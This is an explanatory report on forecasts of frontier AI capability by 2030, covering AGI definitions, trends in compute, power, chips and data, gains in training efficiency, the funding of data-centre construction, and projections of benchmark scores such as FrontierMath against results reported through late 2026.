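# How capable AI could be by 2030: the forecasts, their assumptions and the case for planning for much more powerful systems

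## What a forecast for 2030 predicts, and what AI can do in late 2026

Researchers, forecasting groups and governments have published widely differing accounts of what the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do around 2030. The scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) range from AI that outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks to AI that outperforms experts at virtually all of them. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. These accounts concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 those include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

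The choice of 2030 is a convention. The Government Office for Science first wrote scenarios for that year in 2023 and kept the date for the 2026 edition, reasoning that outcomes by 2030 would stay relevant to policymakers while a description of particular models would soon be out of date. The date also suits planners because it is near enough for current trends to offer some guidance, and far enough away that a law or a data centre begun now could be in operation. It is also the end of the range that some industry insiders have given for human-level AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) noted early in the year that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier laboratories, expected AI of roughly human-level general ability within one to four years. Central estimates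 from the prediction markets and computing-based models in the same review were somewhat later, in the 2030s.

### How developers build and test AI systems

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train it, the developer repeatedly runs data such as text and images through the model, measures how far each output is from its target, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The developer then refines the model for particular kinds of task, which is called post-training. Developers can also have a finished model use more computation on each question by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from these later techniques, though bigger initial training runs still help.

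Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Forecasters rely heavily on compute because models have improved fairly steadily as developers used more of it, and because outsiders can estimate it from chip sales and data-centre construction.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Sarma and colleagues observed that models often reach the top of the scale on a leading benchmark within two years of its release, after which it can no longer measure progress. They also noted that test questions sometimes leak into the training data and inflate the scores.

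An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions instead of giving a single answer. Software around the model, often called a scaffold, gives it tools such as a web browser or a command line and feeds the result of each action back to it, until the model finishes the job or hits a limit. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, analyse scientific data, and install and test software this way, among other jobs.

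### Projections, forecasts and scenarios

A projection extends a trend under stated assumptions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) provided the trend behind a well-known projection. The researchers, mostly from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, timed skilled people on a range of software tasks. They then calculated each AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task that it completes half the time. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of around 110 minutes. If that pace continued for the 68 months from April 2025 to December 2030, the time horizon would double nearly ten times, to about 1,500 hours, or some nine months of full-time human work. One can calculate this figure without believing it, because it depends on the assumed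 doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, the more recent pace that Anthropic reported in June 2026 according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the result is more than a century of full-time work.

A forecaster commits to a probability or a best guess. Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of many users, is a standard source of forecasts. In early 2026, its median date for artificial general intelligence was about 2033, according to Sarma and colleagues.

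A scenario describes a possible future without saying how likely it is. In "Take-Off", the most extreme of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios, AI progress accelerates, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, many people lose their jobs, and developers neglect safety as they race one another. The office did not assign it a probability, because officials are meant to use it to test whether a policy would still work in such a future. For the same reason, the office left out any response by the UK government, so each scenario assumes that ministers do nothing new, which few forecasters would expect.

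Newspapers tend to mix up two kinds of forecast date, the most likely single year (the mode) and the year by which the running total of probability first passes 50% (the median). An imaginary forecaster might think that current methods will reach some milestone soon if they can reach it at all, and that otherwise the wait could be very long. The forecaster gives the milestone a 3% chance of arriving in 2027, 6% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, then 8%, 6%, 5% and 4% for the next four years, and spreads the remaining 49% over later decades and "never". The mode is 2030 and the median is 2034, so "most likely in 2030" and "even odds by 2034" both describe this forecast. "Most likely in 2030" is a weak claim, because the forecaster gives that year only a 10% chance and thinks it 72% likely that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of it.

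Distributions with a long tail of late dates are common in this field, so a modal date usually falls earlier than a median one.

### Ability, use and effect

Two forecasters can also appear to disagree because they are predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events. First, a system with a given capability comes into existence, probably inside the company that built it. Later, people use that capability in ordinary products and work. Later still, it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

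The AI models on sale are already some months behind the newest ones that exist. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that when METR investigated Anthropic's internal research in the autumn of 2026, it found staff working with a series of unreleased models, the first of which had finished training in July.

The length of the later gaps is harder to predict. Productivity across American manufacturing took two to four decades to rise after factories first adopted electric power. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more by early 2026, although the share of people using AI probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But user counts overstate the speed of adoption because they include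 people who ask a chatbot one question a week. The electricity precedent applies to larger changes in how firms work, such as handing their accounts to an AI agent.

The same level of use can also have different effects, since a widely used tool can raise the wages of the people who use it or put them out of work. The Government Office for Science treated job losses as part of adoption in its 2023 scenarios, but made them a separate uncertainty in the 2026 edition.

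### What counts as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues define it much as OpenAI's founding charter does, as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They acknowledge that it is unclear which work counts and how much of it is "most". Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a term from recent forecasting models, must be at least as good as the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Metaculus defines AGI by specific tests so that its forecasting question can eventually be settled. These tests set a lower bar than many common definitions, which is probably part of the reason its forecast of 2033 is relatively early.

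Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey used the same name for something much easier, machines that carry out most professions as well as a typical human. A large 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues shows that forecasts depend heavily on the wording of the question. Researchers gave a median of 2047 for the year when HLMI would be as likely as not, but 2116 for the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

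That is a difference of 69 years between two definitions that look nearly equivalent. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the time it takes to deploy a capability across the economy, but in their methods chapter they list the gap among the effects of wording. Wording is the better explanation, because both survey questions told respondents to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first if the questions are read literally. Respondents seem to have pictured something different when they read "occupation". A survey date for "human-level AI" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the question was worded.

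Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

By late 2026, it was unclear whether AGI had already arrived. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its co-founder Greg Brockman declared that it had, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Two months later, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, considered whether a newer model was AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He used a deliberately narrow definition, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, and still answered "almost".

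### The frontier in December 2026

Agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In March 2024 the time horizon of the leading models was about four minutes. By February 2026 it was 12 hours, and METR then put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is two working days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and stronger models have come out since. The change has been more abrupt in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in the subject. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Two independent groups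 confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Since September, people had already used AI to solve hundreds of other long-open problems, including 706 in a single release by OpenAI in October, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

AI also writes most of the code at leading laboratories. The Decoder reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's products, and more than 90% of all the company's code by its leadership's estimate. Jacobs, in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, reported that Google's share reached 75% in April, up from about 25% in October 2024. But Google's engineers review what the AI produces, and Anthropic said that its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain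 in productivity. People still direct the research, even at Anthropic, where METR found that progress was about twice as fast as before.

AI still does much ordinary work badly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results for real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges decided whether a paying client would accept the work. Claude Fable 5, a model of June 2026, succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test first came out. In November the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its index of combined benchmark scores.

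Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness", and the weaknesses it refers to have changed this year. In February Bengio and colleagues illustrated it with models that miscounted the objects in a picture. By November Mollick was describing failures of judgement in One Useful Thing. He had Fable 5.2 choose a research question in entrepreneurship, find the data and write the paper. He thought the first result was better than what a second-year doctoral student would produce, but it was 182 pages long because the model had answered every criticism with a new analysis and had never cut anything.

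## Computing power, money, energy and efficiency up to 2030

Most projections for 2030 start from the resources that go into AI, because their growth is easier to extrapolate than that of AI's abilities. The longest-running trend is in compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to five-fold a year since 2010. By comparison, mobile phone use only doubled each year at its fastest, in the 1980s, which raises the question of how long compute can keep growing at this rate.

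### Four physical limits

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), Epoch AI examined four possible limits on the size of training runs: electrical power, chips, training data, and the time lost to delays inside the computer cluster. For each, the researchers estimated the supply in 2030, the share one company could get, and the training run that share would allow. They concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible. That is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. GPT-4 in turn used about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, a 2019 model that produced only rudimentary text.

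The ranges around that figure are wide:

| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1 to 5 gigawatts |
| Power across linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 to 45 gigawatts |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents for one run |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Web text plus images, audio and video |
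| Delays in the cluster | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Hardware much like that of 2024 |

Epoch expected power to run short first. Its calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That cluster needed up to 27 megawatts, including cooling and supporting equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch assumed that by 2030 chips would do four times as much work per unit of energy, that switching to less precise arithmetic would double this again, and that runs would last three times as long, spreading the work over more days. Together these factors cut the power requirement 24-fold, to roughly 200 times that of Meta's cluster, or about 6 gigawatts (GW). An aluminium smelter, one of the most power-intensive types of industrial site, draws around 1 GW.

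By 2030, the leading AI company might have slightly more than the 6 GW it would need for one training run. American data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024, and at 15% growth a year they would have about 90 GW by 2030. Epoch expected ordinary internet and cloud services to take 60 GW of that. If the leading AI company held a third of the remaining 30 GW and used 80% of its share for one run, that run would have 8 GW. The company would have to train the model across several sites at once.

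Time is a bigger obstacle to supplying power than money is. Epoch calculated that if developers paid for their own gas-fired power stations, power would cost them about 40% as much as the chips in 2030. A gas or solar plant takes under two years to build, but a transmission line takes about ten. New American plants were waiting five years on average for a grid connection, and a large transformer can take two years to arrive.

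Chip production looked like less of a constraint. In 2024 Nvidia's H100s took up only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The bottlenecks were in packaging, where TSMC joins processor and memory into one unit, and in the specialised memory itself. Suppliers were expanding both by 30% to 100% a year. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s, and Epoch's middle estimate was that one company could use the equivalent of 100 million for training.

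The data limit is the most uncertain. The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and Epoch estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion, roughly 30 times as many. Developers get the best results by enlarging the model in proportion to the data, so 30 times the data allows 30 × 30, or 900, times the compute. That would support a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and images, audio and video might triple the supply of data. But Bengio and colleagues estimate the stock of high-quality public text at only about 10 trillion tokens, and developers are already close to using all of it.

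Both groups therefore rely on synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves. A model can attempt a mathematics or programming problem many times, and the developer keeps the attempts that a computer verifies. Epoch AI estimated that the Chinese developer DeepSeek turned tens of millions of human-written tokens into trillions of new ones in this way when it trained its R1 model. The method is weaker where answers are hard to check. Bengio and colleagues warn that in creative writing or strategic planning, errors can build up from one generation of training to the next. The data limit may therefore vary by type of work, and could be a long way off for programming but already close for work that depends on judgement.

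Delays inside the cluster are the last limit that training would reach. In each training step, the cluster runs a batch of examples through the model, computes the errors and updates the model. Each step must finish before the next begins. More chips allow a bigger batch but do not shorten the step, and past a certain size a bigger batch adds little. Distance makes each step longer. Epoch AI imagined data centres on an 11,000 km fibre loop around the United States, where signals would need at least 110 milliseconds per step. A 300-day run could then fit 240 million steps. At 60 million tokens a step, that would still allow about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, or 300 times the run that Epoch thought feasible.

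### The cost of a training run in 2030

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI projected what would happen if trends continued. The largest training run would use about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, half of Epoch's earlier estimate of what was feasible. The biggest cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to do that much computation. The hardware would cost about $200 billion, and the run would draw roughly 10 GW. A developer would use the hardware for many purposes over several years, so any one model would cost billions of dollars.

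The later estimate covers half the compute but needs more power than the 6 GW of the earlier one, probably mostly because it assumes a shorter training run, although the methods also differ. By 2025 frontier runs seemed to have settled at about two months. A developer that trains for much longer risks losing to a rival that starts later with better chips and methods. In 2024 Epoch had assumed that runs would become three times as long. Without that assumption, its older method gives about 8 GW for 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch conceded that more than a few gigawatts might be logistically impossible by 2030, but it thought that developers could manage by spreading the work over several sites and adding their own solar panels, batteries or gas generators.

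Investment was the largest uncertainty in the 2025 projection. Epoch based its case for continued investment partly on the revenue of AI companies, which had been growing two- to three-fold a year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 at that pace. It also cited chip orders and building plans that matched the trend until about 2028, and the potential economic gains. In one simple model, doubling output on half of all remote-work tasks would add 7% to 10% to GDP. The argument is somewhat circular, because investors will fund the compute if they expect AI to become valuable enough, and Epoch expects it to do so largely because of that funding. Investment could keep growing this way for years, as it already has, but it could also stop for reasons unrelated to the technology.

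### 125-fold or 3,000-fold

The second *International AI Safety Report* contains two figures for the growth of training compute by 2030. In the summary of their chapter on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues write that compute could grow 125-fold without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. In the chapter itself, they extend the recent trend of five-fold growth a year and arrive at roughly 3,000-fold. They do not explain the difference, but it seems to come only from how many years they counted. Five-fold annual growth multiplies compute by 125 after three years and by 3,125 after five. The period from the report's publication in February 2026 to the end of 2030 is about five years.

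The smaller figure is nevertheless easier to reconcile with the physical limits. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. A run 125 times larger would use about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, well below Epoch's estimate of what is feasible, while one 3,125 times larger would use 1.6 × 10³⁰, eight times that estimate and close to the top of the range for power.

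Chips raise the same difficulty. According to Epoch AI, a frontier run in 2025 used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while it lasted, and total capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year. Epoch concluded that runs could grow faster than total capacity, and for a while they can. But if capacity kept growing at that rate and runs grew five-fold a year, a single run would need about 120% of the world's capacity after five years. If runs grew four-fold a year, it would need about 40%, which is as much as Epoch thought the best-supplied company might own.

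Epoch describes its projection of 10²⁹ FLOP as 1,000 times the compute of "today's" largest models, which implies a starting point of about 10²⁶ FLOP, but it is only 200 times the compute used to train Grok 4. To get from there to 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, the compute used in the largest training run would have to grow about 2.6-fold a year. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take three-fold growth. Developers disclose little about their training, so there may already be bigger runs than Grok 4, in which case even slower growth would be enough. Five-fold annual growth through 2030 is therefore an optimistic assumption, and three-fold is probably a better central one.

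### How better methods stretch compute

Developers also use compute more efficiently every year, through better model designs, data and training procedures. Researchers usually measure this gain by how much less training compute a newer model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study with a central estimate of a three-fold gain each year, though its data were compatible with gains from two-fold to six-fold. They give the example of GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

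Over four years, efficiency would improve 16-fold at a rate of two-fold a year and about 1,300-fold at six-fold a year. Bengio and colleagues seem to have underestimated this compounding. They write that progress at the upper end of the range could let developers match a given level of ability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030, but a gain of that size needs only about two- to three-fold progress a year.

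The range is wide partly because the result depends on which test the researchers choose and which models they compare. They often have to estimate how much compute went into a model because its developer has not disclosed it. Leaked test questions can also raise a newer model's score, and the calculation would then overstate the gain in efficiency.

Forecasters disagree more deeply about whether efficiency gains depend on scale. Suppose that a new design matches an old one with half the compute in a small experiment, but with a hundredth of the compute at the size of a frontier model. The design then has no single efficiency gain, and someone who compares frontier models across the years will credit better methods with progress that would not have happened if the models had stayed small. Epoch AI argues that the most important innovations, such as the Transformer, the design behind current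 language models, are general methods for putting more compute to use. It also cites some evidence that researchers need growing amounts of compute to discover them. If that is right, slower growth in compute would also slow efficiency gains. Those who think that good ideas can make up for scarce chips have to assume that efficiency gains are largely independent of growth in compute.

The price of using AI has fallen much faster than training has become more efficient. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Its summary of key findings notes that its estimates for particular milestones have ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. These figures should not be used to calculate effective compute, because they combine the effects of better methods, cheaper chips and lower profit margins, and because they measure how quickly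 an existing ability becomes cheap, not how quickly the best models improve. Lower prices have not reduced spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) pointed out that usage has grown faster than costs have fallen.

Inference compute is the compute a model uses while it runs, for instance to reason before it answers. To some extent it can replace training compute. Epoch AI estimates that a developer who uses about ten times more of one can use ten times less of the other. A company that uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 to run it could instead train a better model with 10 units and deliver the same quality with 10 units of inference, reducing its total from 101 units to 20. Because of this trade-off, Epoch expects companies to keep spending comparable amounts of compute on both, so the rise of reasoning models need not end the growth of training runs. In practice, inference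 has taken 60% to 80% of the compute. The trade-off also means that ability in 2030 will depend partly on how much compute a user can afford for each question, not only on the size of the largest training run.

### Effective compute from 2026 to 2030

Effective compute combines the two trends by multiplying the growth in compute by the gain in efficiency. If from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 training compute grows five-fold a year and efficiency three-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Over four years that is 15 × 15 × 15 × 15, or about 50,000-fold. If compute only doubles each year while efficiency keeps its pace, the result is 6 × 6 × 6 × 6, or about 1,300-fold. Other combinations give the following totals:

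| Growth in compute a year | Efficiency 2-fold a year | Efficiency 3-fold a year | Efficiency 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 256 | 1,300 | 21,000 |
| 3-fold | 1,300 | 6,600 | 105,000 |
| 5-fold | 10,000 | 51,000 | 810,000 |

Efficiency matters more than the public debate about chips and power suggests. Slowing compute growth from five-fold to two-fold a year shrinks the four-year total by a factor of 39, while the uncertainty about efficiency changes it by a factor of 81. But the table treats compute and efficiency as independent. If efficiency gains depend on scale, the two would tend to slow together, and the total after an investment slump would more likely be nearer 256 than 1,300. None of the rates allows for AI systems doing more of the research.

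Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between compute and how well a model predicts the next token of a text. Each ten-fold increase in compute brings a similar improvement, so it makes more sense to compare the number of ten-fold steps than the total increases. A 50,000-fold increase contains 4.7 such steps and a 1,300-fold increase contains 3.1. On this count, the scenario in which compute only doubles each year still produces about two thirds as much progress.

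Better text prediction does not reliably bring a matching gain in useful ability. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws. Epoch AI cites a calculation that differences in training compute account for only 45% of the variation between models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of advanced science questions. Some abilities also appear suddenly. Models could hardly add large numbers until users prompted them to work step by step, which improved their performance sharply.

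Epoch itself thought that compute could help forecast scores on tests where models were already improving, but not when AI would match skilled people at every cognitive task, because nobody knows how much compute that takes or whether compute alone is enough. It gave proving a substantive new theorem without human help as an example of a task on which more compute had brought little visible progress. By the autumn of 2026, people had used AI to solve hundreds of long-open mathematical problems. Epoch had called such a development plausible before 2030, but its figures for chips and electric power gave no specific reason to expect it by 2026.

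### Spending and construction in 2026

The physical build-out has kept pace with the projections so far. Amazon built one of the largest AI data centres for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. According to Epoch AI, it has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 GW, and it cost about $35 billion. If it ran at 40% of its peak speed for 100 days, it could complete a training run of about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is five times the size of Grok 4's training run, an increase equal to one year of growth at the old rate. Epoch AI calculates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and by November SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee held it. Power for frontier training has been growing 2.1-fold a year. Three more years at that rate would take a 1.1 GW site to 10 GW.

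The supply of chips is also ahead of what Epoch thought necessary in 2024. It estimated then that the world would need about 100 million H100 equivalents by 2030 for one company to train at the projected scale. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the stock had passed 15 million by January 2026. At 2.3-fold growth a year, it would reach 100 million in the first half of 2028. But growth has slowed, according to Epoch, with the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly six-fold in 2023.

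Frontier developers have been growing faster than that. In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing four-fold a year and OpenAI's three-fold. Such developers can outpace the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. As that share rises, they will be less able to grow by taking more of the industry's output. Chip output would then have to grow faster to sustain their pace. With capital spending on AI already approaching $1 trillion a year, Epoch AI thinks this would require dramatic changes in the economy.

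Customers want more compute than the industry can supply. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate if all of them ran the same large open model. They could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for the very long requests common in AI agents' work, because the chips then have to reread a large store of earlier text from memory for every new token. Emberson and Sevilla expected this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. Demand seemed to be growing about ten-fold a year, judging by rough indicators such as the number of tokens Google processes. At these rates, the ratio of demand to supply would triple every year. Using a new index that takes account of memory and of communication between chips, Epoch AI later found somewhat faster growth in supply,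 with capacity for agents' work growing 4.6-fold in the year to November.

Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* noted that developers have taken rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use a model, and the blocking of third-party tools as signs of a "compute crunch". The shortage supports the projections in one respect, since it gives investors evidence that customers will pay for more capacity. But a company with too few chips may also choose to use them to serve customers and postpone its next big training run. Epoch's trade-off between training and inference is an argument against that choice over several years, but a company with customers waiting this quarter may make it anyway.

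The projections are most vulnerable on funding. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest builders of data centres, spent nearly $500 billion on capital investment in 2025. That investment had been growing by 70% a year, while their cash flow from operations was growing by only 23%. Epoch AI calculated that, on those trends, investment would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. If investment kept growing by 70% a year until 2030, it would reach about $7 trillion in that year, nearly a quarter of the present GDP of the United States. That is hard to imagine unless AI has transformed the economy by then. However, the projected training run does not depend on that growth, because its $200 billion cluster would cost less than a third of what the largest builders expected to invest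 in 2026 alone.

The builders' own cash no longer covers their spending, so they have turned to outside investors. Alphabet raised $85 billion by issuing shares, and Amazon and Nvidia sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* concluded from Anthropic's expansion that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in AI computing power.

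AI shares then fell, with an index of chip makers losing a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). A company whose shares have fallen must give up more ownership to raise the same amount, and builders had just begun to rely on outside money. The fall also weakens one of the arguments in Epoch's *AI in 2030*, which took Nvidia's high valuation as a sign that investors expected much larger revenues from AI. It is still unclear whether the fall has changed any building plans. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, but that quarter ended before the sell-off.

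Even a severe squeeze would probably have little effect on the models of 2027, because the chips and buildings for them are already on order or under construction. The effects would appear in 2029 and 2030, the years on which the largest projections depend.

Opposition to data centres would also take years to have its full effect. In an early case, two utilities contested Amazon's plan to buy 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, arguing that Amazon would avoid its share of the cost of the grid. By November 2026, one of investors' worries was that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might slow construction, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). No one knows how much capacity such opposition will prevent. But Epoch AI put the lead time for a rapid expansion of the power supply at three to five years,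 so a company that wants several more gigawatts for a training run in 2030 has to commit to them by the end of 2027.

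## Projecting test scores forward

Forecasters mostly use benchmarks to turn a forecast of computing power into a forecast of ability. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI plotted the best benchmark scores against the models' release dates. These curves leave out compute, so they hold only if developers keep adding compute and improving their methods about as fast as they did before the study.

### From percentages to odds

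Scores on a benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero while the test is too hard, climb quickly through the middle of the range, and flatten when only the hardest questions remain. A straight line through the percentages rises too slowly at first and later passes 100%.

Forecasters extrapolate the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves 2% of the problems on a test has odds of 2 to 98, or 0.020. At 4%, the odds are 4 to 96, or 0.042, about twice as high. A rise from 10% to 20% also slightly more than doubles the odds, from 0.11 to 0.25, although it adds ten percentage points instead of two. Doubling the odds would take a model from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%.

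If the odds grow by the same factor every year, their logarithm rises in a straight line and the percentage traces out the S. Suppose that the best score on a test is 2% and the odds quadruple each year:

| Year | Odds of success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 57% |
| 4 | 5.2 | 84% |
| 5 | 21 | 95% |

A forecaster who assumed the first year's gain of 5.5 points would repeat each year would expect 24% in year 4, when the true figure is 84%. But the odds are hard to measure when scores are low. On a test of 50 problems, a score of 2% is one solved problem, and a second lucky answer doubles it. Projecting the odds works better once models score in the middle of the range.

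Epoch AI kept only the scores of models that had plausibly held the record when they came out. It rescaled each test so that random guessing earned 0% and a perfect score stayed at 100%. On a test with four options per question, for example, guessing earns 25%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 20%. Epoch then fitted an S-curve and drew a band around it that should contain 90% of new results. It calculated the band on the assumption that progress follows the fitted curve, and warned that the full uncertainty was larger.

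### Epoch's projections and the results so far

The study covered software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. Its main dated projections were for the following tests, where "solved" means that models score near the top of the scale:

| Test | What a model has to do | Expected to be solved | Solved by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix small faults in real software | 2026 | Probably |
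| RE-Bench | Complete research engineering tasks of about eight hours | 2027 | Unclear |
| FrontierMath | Answer mathematics questions up to expert level | 2027 at the earliest | Yes |
| PoseBusters | Predict how small molecules bind to proteins | Within a few years | Unclear |
| ProtocolQA | Answer questions about laboratory procedures | By 2030 | Unclear |

Scores have risen fastest in mathematics. FrontierMath has several hundred unpublished problems in four tiers, the last of which is research-level mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. When the test was new, the mathematician Terence Tao thought that in the near term only a specialist, or perhaps a graduate student with an AI and algebra software, could solve its hardest problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* recorded that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, solved 6 of the 48 problems in Tier 4,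 or 13%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* put GPT-5.2 Pro, released that December, at 31%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The odds of success had grown roughly 280-fold in eleven months, or about eight doublings.

Some of that rise came from repairs to the test. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review by Epoch AI flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems in Tier 4, which leaves 41. Astra's score corresponds to 40 of them. If every correction changed the accepted answer, 19 of the original 48 problems were impossible to get right, and no model could have scored above about 60%. GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% would then already have been about half the highest possible score. Models improved very quickly, but less abruptly than the published scores suggest.

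In mathematics, AI was about four years early in reaching the level that Epoch AI had described for 2030. Epoch had expected a model that solved FrontierMath to help mathematicians sketch arguments, find relevant results and put proofs into a form that a computer can check. It thought AI might plausibly prove substantial results on its own before 2030. People have since used AI to solve hundreds of long-open problems. According to OpenAI, Astra helped to show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

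In software engineering, Epoch AI expected AI in 2030 to fix bugs, add features and solve difficult but well-defined scientific programming problems without help. Agents already do much of the bug fixing and feature writing. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 70% in 2025, and developers have since moved on to harder tests. OpenAI left SWE-bench Verified out of Astra's launch results. On Terminal-Bench Science, where agents do scientific work at a command line, Astra scored 64.6%, compared with 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model only two months older. That is fast progress towards solving scientific programming problems, though the test is not yet solved. On the main part of FrontierCode, another programming test, Astra scored 53.3%, no better than the 53.5% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from June.

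RE-Bench is harder to judge. Nobody knows the highest possible score, so Epoch AI set 100% at the low end of the estimates for it, and the projected date depends partly on that choice. METR's time horizons of 16 hours or more suggest that eight-hour tasks are within reach, but METR measured those horizons on a different mix of tasks.

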